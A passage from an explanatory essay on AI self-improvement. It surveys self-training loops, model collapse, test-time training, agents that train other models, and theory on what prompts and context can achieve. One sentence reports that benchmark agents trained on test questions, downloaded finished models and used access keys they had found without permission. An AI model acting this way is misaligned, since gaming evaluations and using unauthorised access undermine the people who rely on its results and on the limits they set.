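This is close to the average twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October. METR regards those polls as very loose evidence. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

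The second step assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is exactly 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the true value is lower, even a tenfold increase in labour might not double progress. The fact that progress did double could be evidence that experiments are a less strict bottleneck than some expected, but this argument is only as reliable as METR's judgement that AI caused most of the change.

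A tenfold speedup of labour would not by itself meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition either. If labour and experiments matter equally, ten times the labour amounts to about 3.2 times the research effort. Spread over at least the 16 ECI points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that increase averages at most about 7% per point, well below the required 15%. Cotra's extrapolation therefore depends on recent gains being much larger than average and on AI's usefulness continuing to grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

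Mowshowitz puts METR's doubling several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. Cotra thinks a naive reading of METR's estimate implies much shorter timelines than the scenario's team has projected. Both start from that estimate, so neither independently supports it. In May 2026, before METR's assessment, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028, a forecast that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Forecasts like these assume that returns stay high while AI takes over the remaining human work, including research judgement.

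Opinion has changed quickly. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (the combined effect of better algorithms and more computing power) would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Such forecasts were probably too low, but that doesn't show that the next increase will be as large as the last.

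*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. A hospital, for example, might need years to adopt a system that a laboratory developed in a month, because the hospital has to retrain staff and decide who is responsible for errors.

In terms of elasticities, they assume a weak link from capability to effects in the wider world. The loop inside a laboratory doesn't include that link, except where revenue pays for computing power, so it could accelerate even if they are right about hospitals. The disagreement about the loop itself is over what kind of task AI research is. If most of it can be split into tasks with checkable answers, such as making training code run faster, returns could stay high for a long time. If progress depends on open-ended work, such as choosing problems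 and deciding which results to trust, that work will limit it. METR's finding of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle which view is right.

### One session

For a single session, A can stand for how good the model's methods are at finding further improvements. Most of the inputs that a laboratory can increase are fixed during a session. The weights usually stay the same, the context has a maximum size, and the user or developer sets the time and computing power. No new training data arrives, and people might contribute nothing after the first instruction.

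In a text-only session, some links are missing. A model might invent a more efficient way to train language models, but it can't run an experiment to test the idea or train a better model with it. Because elasticities multiply along a path, one missing link gives the whole path from better algorithms to a more capable researcher an elasticity of zero. The only remaining loop goes through the context, where a better plan may help the model write a still better one. That loop's elasticity is probably well below 1, because the same weights have to interpret every plan and repeated revision without outside feedback tends to level off.

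A checker lets the model test its ideas. This can make the work much better, but the model gets better at improving things only if it also learns a better method from the results. If the model can edit its harness, it can build up such methods there, since a better tool for finding faults may help it build the next tool. The weights still limit how well it can design and use those tools.

With training access, the system can also improve itself by changing its weights. But the supply of chips and the length of the session are still fixed, and each cycle of improvement includes a training run. Suppose a session has time for three runs, and the first improves the system's methods by 10%. After three runs, the total improvement is about 31% with an elasticity of 0.5, 33% with an elasticity of 1, and 35% with an elasticity of 1.5. With so few runs, it is almost impossible to tell whether improvement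 would eventually accelerate or fade.

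## How a model's own output can change weights

Training needs text and some way to score it, and a language model can produce both. In a session with training access, a model can therefore write the data for its own next version.

### The basic loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many questions.
2. An evaluator checks the answers, and the software discards those that fail.
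3. The training software adjusts the weights to make the remaining answers more probable, as it does with human text in pretraining.
4. The new model answers questions, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at each of 1,000 arithmetic problems and is right 30% of the time. The evaluator keeps about 2,400 of the 8,000 answers. The model could already write every one of them, so it may seem odd that training on them helps. It helps because the 5,600 wrong answers are missing. A model that learned the filtered answers perfectly would follow

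p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · V(x, y) / P_old(pass | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x, V is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and P_old(pass | x) is the old model's chance of passing. If that chance is 0.30, the probability of a particular correct answer rises from 0.06 to 0.20. Real training achieves only part of this increase, but some of the gain carries over to problems outside the training set.

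The model learns little from hard problems in this loop. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all 8 attempts fail about 92% of the time, and the problem contributes no data. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues addressed this in *STaR* (2022), the best-known early version of the loop. When their model failed, they showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had never seen the answer. On a test of common-sense questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 72.5% with these hints, 68.8% without them, and 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning. The model wrote its own explanations, but people had supplied the correct answers used to judge them.

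Checking only the final answer also lets lucky guesses with bad reasoning into the training data. Chen and colleagues describe a later method, ReST-MCTS*, which estimates how good each step is by exploring many continuations of a partial solution. Another method, Re-ReST, uses feedback from the environment to repair failed attempts so that they can also be used for training.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the model as its own evaluator. Llama 2 70B wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the training software then raised the probability of the highest-scoring response relative to the lowest-scoring one. Over three versions of the model, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. This is recursive in a small way, since each round of training also changed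 the evaluator, which is part of the system that produces the improvement. However, another language model decided the wins. Such judges tend to favour longer responses, and the model's responses more than doubled in length.

### Newer loops and self-distillation

Some recent loops need even less outside input. Self-Verified Distillation starts with questions without answers. The model writes solutions, checks them itself and trains on those it accepts. Chen and colleagues report that this improves its results in mathematics, science and programming. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model also invents the problems. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger tries to create problems at the edge of what the solver can do, and the solver trains on them.

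Such loops can be unstable even with a good evaluator. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lin trained a model on programming tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail reward. The model's first-attempt success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes nearly to zero. Standard methods for keeping the weights close to their earlier values didn't prevent this.

A pass or a fail is also very little feedback for an answer of 500 tokens. On-policy self-distillation, a method that spread in 2026, gives feedback on every token. One model plays two roles. As the student it sees only the question x, and as the teacher it also sees some extra information c, such as a reference solution. The student writes an answer, and training reduces the sum

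Σₜ D( p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), p(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where D measures how much the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token differ. Suppose the student has written "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 ×" and gives the token "4" a probability of 0.6. The teacher has seen the solution and gives it 0.95, so training moves the student towards 0.95. The teacher doesn't have to be a better model. It has the same weights and an easier task.

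The teacher's extra information can also distort what the student learns. A teacher that has been given the answer tends to write shorter, more direct text. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis which found that much of the training signal concerned this difference in style, and that it could destabilize training. On questions about images, the teacher can take the answer from the reference text without using the picture, so the student learns to guess from language alone.

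One method uses neither an evaluator nor extra information. The software samples programs from the model with settings that exclude improbable tokens, then trains the model on every program sampled. Chen and colleagues report that this improved code generation. The training used no information about which programs worked, so the model must have become more consistent at something it could already do.

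### Sharpening or new abilities

Training a model on the answers it prefers among its own makes it produce reliably what it could previously produce only sometimes. Researchers call this effect sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can be better at checking answers than at generating them, so training on its preferred answers uses that skill to improve its first attempts.

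In the simplest case, the model's own probabilities serve as the evaluator. Chen and colleagues cite work that treats sampling, self-rewarding training and self-distillation as one operation, related to the power distribution

p_new(y) = p(y)^β / Σ p(z)^β

in which the sum covers all possible answers z. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 2 they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This is helpful if the most common answer is right, but if the right answer was the one at 0.3, it has become rarer. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero however often one repeats the step.

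If sharpening were the whole story, self-training would be a form of elicitation, and it would stop once the model always gave the answer it rated highest. To test this, one can let the original model and the trained model each make many attempts at the same problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

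If the original model has a probability p = 0.02 of solving a problem on each attempt, it will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Training that raises p to 0.60 makes the model far more useful, but the original could already solve the problem. If the original had failed all 256 attempts, a new ability would be more plausible, though not certain, because a model with p = 0.01 fails all 256 about 8% of the time. The test also needs fresh problems and a check of the reasoning, since memorized answers and lucky guesses would otherwise count as successes.

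Yue, Chen and colleagues ran such a comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models solved more when given many. This supports the sharpening account, as does Song and colleagues' finding that self-trained models lost some of their rare correct answers. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, gives evidence against it. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved some problems that its original version failed on every attempt.

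These findings can both be right, because making a model more reliable on small steps can let it solve problems that it could almost never solve before. If a problem has 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 4% of the time, even though none of the steps is new to it. The solutions can then become training data for longer problems, which lets the loop move beyond the problems that anyone could have observed the original model solving.

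A model can't learn everything this way. Chen and colleagues cite a negative result on search procedures that a model can carry out step by step but can't learn through fine-tuning on records of those steps. More rounds of the same training wouldn't help it learn them.

### Model collapse

A model trained in a loop can also lose abilities through model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data.

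Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A 90% of the time, method B 9% and method C 1%, and that each new generation trains on 100 answers from the last and learns their proportions exactly. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 answers uses method C. If so, neither the second model nor any later one will use it. Later generations can lose methods in the same way until only one remains, and there is a 10% chance that it won't be A.

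This drift is slow. The chance that two answers use different methods starts at 18% and falls, on average, by a hundredth of its value per generation, so it takes about 69 generations to halve. With 10,000 answers per generation, it would take almost 7,000 generations. Sharpening is much faster. One round with β = 2 raises method A to 99% of answers and cuts method C from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. In a loop of a few rounds, the preference for common answers is therefore probably a bigger danger than bad luck in sampling.

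The usual remedy is to keep some real data. If 10 of the 100 training answers always come from the original human text, a lost method C has about a 10% chance of returning in each generation, and its average share stays at 1% indefinitely. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite research that found that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can cause collapse, but "collapse" there means that adding more data stops improving the model, which is much milder than the model forgetting its methods.

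An outside check such as a proof checker prevents false proofs from accumulating, but it doesn't preserve variety. If methods A, B and C are all valid, it accepts answers that use only A. To keep B and C in use, the loop also needs something like a reward for unusual solutions or a supply of problems on which A fails. Chen and colleagues cite a study which found that self-play lasts only if people manage both what enters the training set and what ties the reward to reality, and that it collapses by default when either fails.

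### Zenil's argument

The computer scientist Hector Zenil has argued that self-training without outside signal must degenerate. In a simple version of the argument, the training data in round t is a mixture,

data_t = α_t · (outside data) + (1 − α_t) · (the model's own output)

and the outside share α_t shrinks towards zero. Two things then go wrong, according to Chen and colleagues' summary. Entropy, a measure of variety, decays as in the example of the three methods. Variance also grows, because each generation copies the last one's random errors and adds its own. If every round shifts a model's estimate of some quantity by about 1 point in a random direction, after 100 rounds the estimate is typically about 10 points off.

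Zenil's argument assumes that the share of outside data approaches zero, so it does not cover a loop that keeps 1% real data forever. It also assumes that the model learns by imitating a finite sample of its own output. A model that runs the programs it writes and keeps those that work receives new information from the computer in every round, even without new human-written data. Whether that information counts as an outside signal is partly a matter of definition, but if it does, Zenil's conclusion is much less discouraging.

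The result also concerns the long run, so it doesn't limit how much a model could gain in the first three or ten rounds, which is all most sessions would have time for. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that practical systems don't have to be purely closed, and that nobody has established how little outside grounding is enough.

### Changing weights during a session

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on a particular problem. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues applied it to ARC, a set of visual puzzles, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The software hid one pair at a time and trained the model to predict it from the rest, using rotated and reflected copies as extra data.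 It then ran the updated model on the puzzle itself and discarded the update before the next one. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way. The training signal was reliable because the example pairs included correct answers.

When no examples exist, a checker can supply the training signal. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on one open problem at a time with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. They wanted a single excellent solution to each problem, so it didn't matter if the model got worse at everything else. The results included programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier programs. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

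In these methods, people designed the training procedure. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, which lets the model write part of it. Given a new passage, the model produces a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. For puzzles, the self-edit specifies how to vary the examples and which training settings to use, such as the learning rate. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model using the self-edit and tests the copy. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that helped, which is the basic loop again with self-edits as the answers.

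Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about passages it could no longer see. It got 32.7% right before any training and 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. Adding its own notes to the training raised this to 39.7%, and after two rounds of learning to write better notes it reached 47.0%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. On a small selection of easy ARC puzzles, learning to write self-edits raised the success rate of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 20% to 72.5%.

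The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is unusually direct evidence that the model became better at writing material that improved it, because the passages and the fine-tuning procedure stayed the same. But people supplied the questions and correct answers used to determine which self-edits helped, and two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

SEAL also shows why such updates are difficult to use. As the researchers applied successive updates, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because each test includes a round of fine-tuning, so testing 1,000 in sequence would take 8 to 12 hours. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a later paper from some of the same group, reduced forgetting by using the model with a demonstration in its context as the teacher. The student trains on its own answers, which keeps its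 behaviour closer to what it was before the update.

### Models that train other models

An agent with training access can also work on a different model, as an engineer would. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest example publicly described in some detail, a system used to improve a 30-billion-weight model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family for a logic-puzzle competition.

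In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same human-written training code. One ran it unchanged to measure random variation, while the other seven each explored a different kind of change. They edited the code and data, launched training runs, fixed failures and reported the results. Another agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round, called the search policy. An earlier design with specialist agents for data, training and evaluation had failed. The researchers attribute this partly to agents building on one another's unfinished work.

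| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | Human-written recipe |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining gains and measuring noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Fitting the type of puzzle that looked weakest |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the types of puzzle |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000. Shi and colleagues consider the system's change of approach after round 3 more important than its score. The system had raised its results on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but its leaderboard score barely changed. When it then gave those puzzles less weight in training, the leaderboard score did not fall. These results led it to stop relying on high internal scores.

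People had prepared much of what the researchers call a discovery. Permanent instructions, which the agents could not edit, already stated that the leaderboard took priority over the internal score and that the gap between them was informative. People had also chosen the base model and written working code for every step. The system consulted the leaderboard after each round, so 0.86 may slightly overstate ability on unseen puzzles. The result also comes from a single campaign on one benchmark. The same system has trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but no human results exist for comparison.

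The model that improved was separate from the agents doing the work, which kept the same weights and carried no memory between rounds. Only the search policy accumulated changes, so it is the part of the improver that may have become better. Shi and colleagues report no side-by-side test of the old and new policies, and the leaderboard gains of 0.01 in each of rounds 3 and 4 don't show whether the new policy was better.

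*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested many agents on smaller jobs of this kind. Each agent receives a base model with up to 4 billion weights, one of seven benchmarks, internet access and 10 hours on one H100 chip. It gets no starting code or data. It may not train on the test questions or substitute another model, and a language model checks for cheating.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a Gemma model to write Python functions. The base model scored zero in a short initial test. Claude's first training run used about 203,000 examples and timed out after almost six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a problem with a missing file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. Claude used its remaining time on a larger training run, which raised the score to 37.3%. The calls to Claude cost $4.62.

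In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the base models and benchmarks. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had trained for general use scored 51.1%. Giving the untrained models a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1%, so part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The agents beat the developers' versions on a few narrow targets. On calling software functions, for example, an agent's version of Gemma scored 89% and the developer's scored 67%. The comparison favors the agents, because the developers wanted a model that was good at everything. Rank and colleagues also caught agents training on test questions, downloading finished models, and using access keys they had found, without permission to use them.

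Newer agents come much closer to the official versions. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. In March, the best agent had closed about a third of the gap, though across four base models. The results remain uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one on function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2% for the official version.

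Anthropic gives each new Claude model a narrower test. The model receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sped it up by about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Data Science Dojo reports a speedup of 69.61 times for the later Mythos 5 on what appears to be the same test.

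These figures partly reflect how slow the original code was, and a laboratory whose training code is already well optimized could not expect similar figures. People also set the goal and the measure in advance. The output is faster code, which does not change Claude's weights. It could help a later Claude only if Anthropic's engineers, or their agents, applied similar improvements to training large models.

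People specified less of the work in another Anthropic experiment, from April 2026. Claude agents investigated how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

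None of these results shows an agent becoming a better trainer of models through its own work. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in industry, where repeated training campaigns kept improving a model's behaviour without improving the process for running the next campaign. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) attempts to change this. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks that agents can run, and records what the agents do. The records can then be used to train the model behind the agent, so that skill at training models enters its weights. If the retrained agent beat the old one in a fair test, it would be better at improving models.

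## What a model with fixed weights can change through its context

Most sessions leave the weights unchanged, so anything a model gains during a session has to come through its context. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say it is contested whether such gains are ever more than elicitation. There are mathematical reasons to think they can be. Text in the context can act like a change to the weights, and a model that writes out its steps can solve problems it otherwise couldn't. But there are tasks that no prompt can make a given model perform, and there is a simple argument that a model without outside information can't learn anything new.

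### Context as a temporary weight update

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. In a typical layer, attention compares the current token with the earlier ones and collects information from those that match best. A feedforward network then processes the result.

In 2022 von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified form of attention can do the same arithmetic as training. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, followed by 4 → ?. One way to fill the gap is to train a tiny model with a single weight w, which predicts y = wx and starts at w = 0. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives the weight after one training step as

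w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

where η is the size of the step. With η = 0.2, the new weight is 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3, so the tiny model predicts 3 × 4 = 12.

Simplified attention gets the same answer without ever calculating w₁. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ to see how well they match, and uses the results to weight the earlier answers:

prediction = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx) = 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12

The two results agree because the order of the multiplications doesn't matter. The rule "multiply by three" came entirely from the prompt. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on many such problems, it learned weights that matched their construction. Standard attention includes another step, so the match is no longer exact. The researchers expected their finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

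Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a more general equivalence. Let a be the output of attention for the current token alone, and a_C its output when the context C is present. The feedforward network begins by multiplying this output by a table of weights, W. Without the context, it would get the same result if its weights were W + ΔW, with

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

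because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_C − a) = Wa_C. In the simplest case all of these are single numbers. If W = 3, a = 2 and a_C = 2.5, the network calculates 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The formula gives ΔW = 3 × 0.5 × 2 / 4 = 0.75, and 3.75 × 2 is also 7.5.

Reading the context has the same effect as this update would, but the computer never carries the update out. The update is also very restricted. It is rank one, meaning that the whole table of changes is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, 20,000 numbers determine all 100 million changes.

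The two calculations agreed to about one part in a million in a ten-layer transformer that Dherin and colleagues trained to fit straight-line relationships. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text and to layers more like those in real models. They also tested it only on straight-line problems, and their analysis covers producing a single token.

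The equivalence shows that context can have the same effect as a weight change, but not that the change is useful. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, it holds for any prompt and any weights, so it would also hold for an untrained network given a nonsense prompt. Their comparison with real training is better evidence of usefulness. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the same examples that another copy was given in its context, and the two copies reduced their errors in similar ways, with changes that pointed in similar directions.

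The equivalent change also differs from token to token. If the next token has a = 4 and a_C = 4.2, the formula gives ΔW = 0.15 instead of 0.75. So in general, no single fixed change to the weights reproduces a context exactly. Dherin and colleagues approximated a context's effect by fitting a single change to as many as 100 queries. The approximation worked better on new queries as they fitted it to more. They tried this only on a one-layer model.

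It is less clear how much large language models learn from the examples in a prompt, as opposed to recognizing a task they already know. Dherin and colleagues review the evidence on both sides. In a 2022 study, replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones did not greatly reduce performance, which suggests that the examples mostly served to identify the task. But later work found that larger models begin to learn from switched labels. If every favourable film review in the prompt is labelled "negative", such a model may start to label favourable reviews that way, although it learned the opposite in training.

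### What written reasoning adds

A transformer can do many computations in parallel, but its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence for each token, however long the problem is. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists 1,000 swaps of two cups each. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order, but a model that has to answer immediately has far fewer than 1,000 layers to do this with. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

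*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer can compute with a given number of written steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this and later results. The table below combines these results.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000 | What some transformer can compute |
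|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve, such as finding which of two symbols is more common |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Also any process that moves between a fixed set of states, such as the ball under the cups |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |
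| Unlimited | No limit | Anything that any computer program can compute |

The gains from linear and polynomial numbers of steps depend on unproven conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out solving every polynomial-time problem in a fixed number of parallel stages. Most researchers consider this very unlikely, but most also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October 2026.

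The number of steps can grow quickly with the length of the input. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer can work out whether one can drive from one place to another on a network of one-way roads in a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the input length in tokens. For a road network that takes 1,000 tokens to describe, that is on the order of a million steps of one token each, enough to fill the whole context of a current Claude model.

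Many short attempts are often a poor substitute for one long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues, using a problem about connections in a network, that one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones. In a similar problem, a route has 20 forks with two roads at each, and only one combination leads to the destination. A short attempt that guesses at every fork succeeds about once in a million tries. If each wrong road soon turns out to be a dead end, a longer attempt that explores one fork at a time tries at most 40 roads.

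These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. The proofs also assume that every step is correct. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes 100,000 tokens without an error only about once in 22,000 runs.

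### A prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing complete. They constructed a single transformer with fixed weights that can calculate any function a computer can, given the right prompt.

The prompt contains a program in a very simple language. Its instructions can move left or right along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the symbol at the current position, or halt. The transformer writes out what happens at each step and can work out the current state of the tapes from this record. The method is fairly efficient, since a calculation that takes an ordinary Turing machine t steps takes the transformer at most on the order of t log t written steps.

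Fixed weights therefore do not necessarily limit a model to a fixed set of tasks. Here the weights act as the processor and the prompt as the program. In principle, such a model could write itself a better program and follow it without any change to its weights.

But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and they assumed exact arithmetic and room to write out as many intermediate steps as the calculation needs. A model trained on human text may follow a program of 50 instructions well and one of 50,000 badly. Someone also has to write the program. The theorem guarantees that a prompt for factoring large numbers exists, just as the theory of ordinary computers guarantees that a program for it exists, but neither supplies a fast method. Turing completeness therefore shows what fixed weights could do with the right text, but to improve itself, the model also has to find that text.

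### What no prompt can make a model do

For some models and tasks, no prompt can produce the right outputs. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a dataset of only two examples that a certain one-layer transformer can't fit with any prompt, however long. This holds even for soft prompts, which are made of freely adjustable numbers instead of words and can therefore express more than text can.

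Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found a limit on what prompts can do. They trained small models to predict coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every degree of bias equally likely. A soft prompt could turn such a model into an ideal predictor for one particular coin, which came up one way 20% of the time. No prompt they tried could do the same for a coin that was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, but retraining the weights could.

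The reason is that the model treats a prompt as evidence about a single coin. After ten heads in a row, an ideal predictor for the two possible coins gives the next head a probability of 80%, because neither coin lands heads more often than that. The model was trained on coins of every bias, so if it learned perfectly, it gives 92%. Starting with a prompt of five heads and five tails lowers this to 73% but makes the model slower to learn. With that prompt, it gives 54% after a single head, where the ideal answer is 68%. More flips in the prompt would only make it more certain that the coin has one particular bias.

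One could explain the two coins to a large language model in English. This probably works because its training text contains many problems stated in words. Genewein and colleagues show that an idealized predictor whose training covered every computable pattern could be prompted to approximate any computable target. The prompt might have to be very long, and they leave open whether a short prompt would be enough. They also note that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the largest models, because nobody knows exactly what patterns their training data contain.

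It is also unclear why soft prompts sometimes fail. A common explanation is that they can't change which tokens a model attends to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes this because it found large changes in attention even though the tuned prompts performed badly.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers using prompts of ordinary tokens and reasonable length. Counting shows why such limits must exist. At 17 bits per token, there are at most 2⁸⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so almost all of those sets of answers have no 50-token prompt that produces them.

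Yu and colleagues also found that a prompt much shorter than the task usually helps little. A very long one can make the transformer give the same answer to all questions that share a length and last token. This can't be true of every model and prompt, since trained models often answer different questions correctly about one long document. Yu and colleagues advise keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. They also found that a prompt reliably carries over to new questions only if it was chosen using more examples than it has tokens. If a model writes itself 500 tokens of instructions after looking at 20 examples, those instructions may mostly fit the quirks of those examples.

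Finding a good prompt can be difficult too. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, and so about as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case. The faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't remove this difficulty, because the P versus NP question is still open. The theorem covers only the worst case, so a model may still find useful instructions easily in practice.

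### Two megabytes and two terabytes

The context is also tiny compared with the weights. A vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens requires 17 bits per token, so a million tokens contain at most 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. A trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes, a million times as much. Measured in bytes, a model can therefore change only about a millionth of what determines its behaviour.

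But the size of a piece of information is a poor measure of how much it can affect. A merge sort program fits in a few hundred bytes and can sort any list, while a list of a billion random numbers takes up gigabytes and has almost no use. Similarly, a short instruction such as "check each result by a second method" can affect everything a model does.

The size limit matters much more for facts that don't follow from a rule. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits, so a full context could hold at most about 500,000 of them, however they were encoded. It is therefore much easier for a model to gain a widely useful method through its context than a large body of unrelated facts.

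### The argument that a closed session can add nothing

Some people would object that all this concerns what someone could put into the context, whereas in a text-only session the model has to write everything itself. The argument has three premises:

1. The output of a text-only session depends only on the weights, the input and chance.
2. Processing these can't add information about the world.
3. A session that adds no information about the world only brings out what the model already had.

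It follows that a text-only session can only elicit. To test the argument, suppose someone asks a model to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller numbers. The model writes:

8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

The first premise is true, because nothing else entered the session. Chance may have helped, for example if the model tried a few numbers at random before it thought of 90². A random choice contains no information about 8,051, but it can make a search faster.

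The second premise is also true in the standard sense of information theory. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so an observer with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about them, and writing them down adds zero bits of information. For the same reason, no amount of calculation can reveal who won an election yesterday if neither the input nor the weights contain evidence about it.

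The third premise is where the argument fails, because it treats whatever the input implies as something the model already has. The factors were implied from the start, but the model may not have known them and couldn't have used them. (A current model may remember the factors of so small a number. The same point would apply to a number of 50 digits.)

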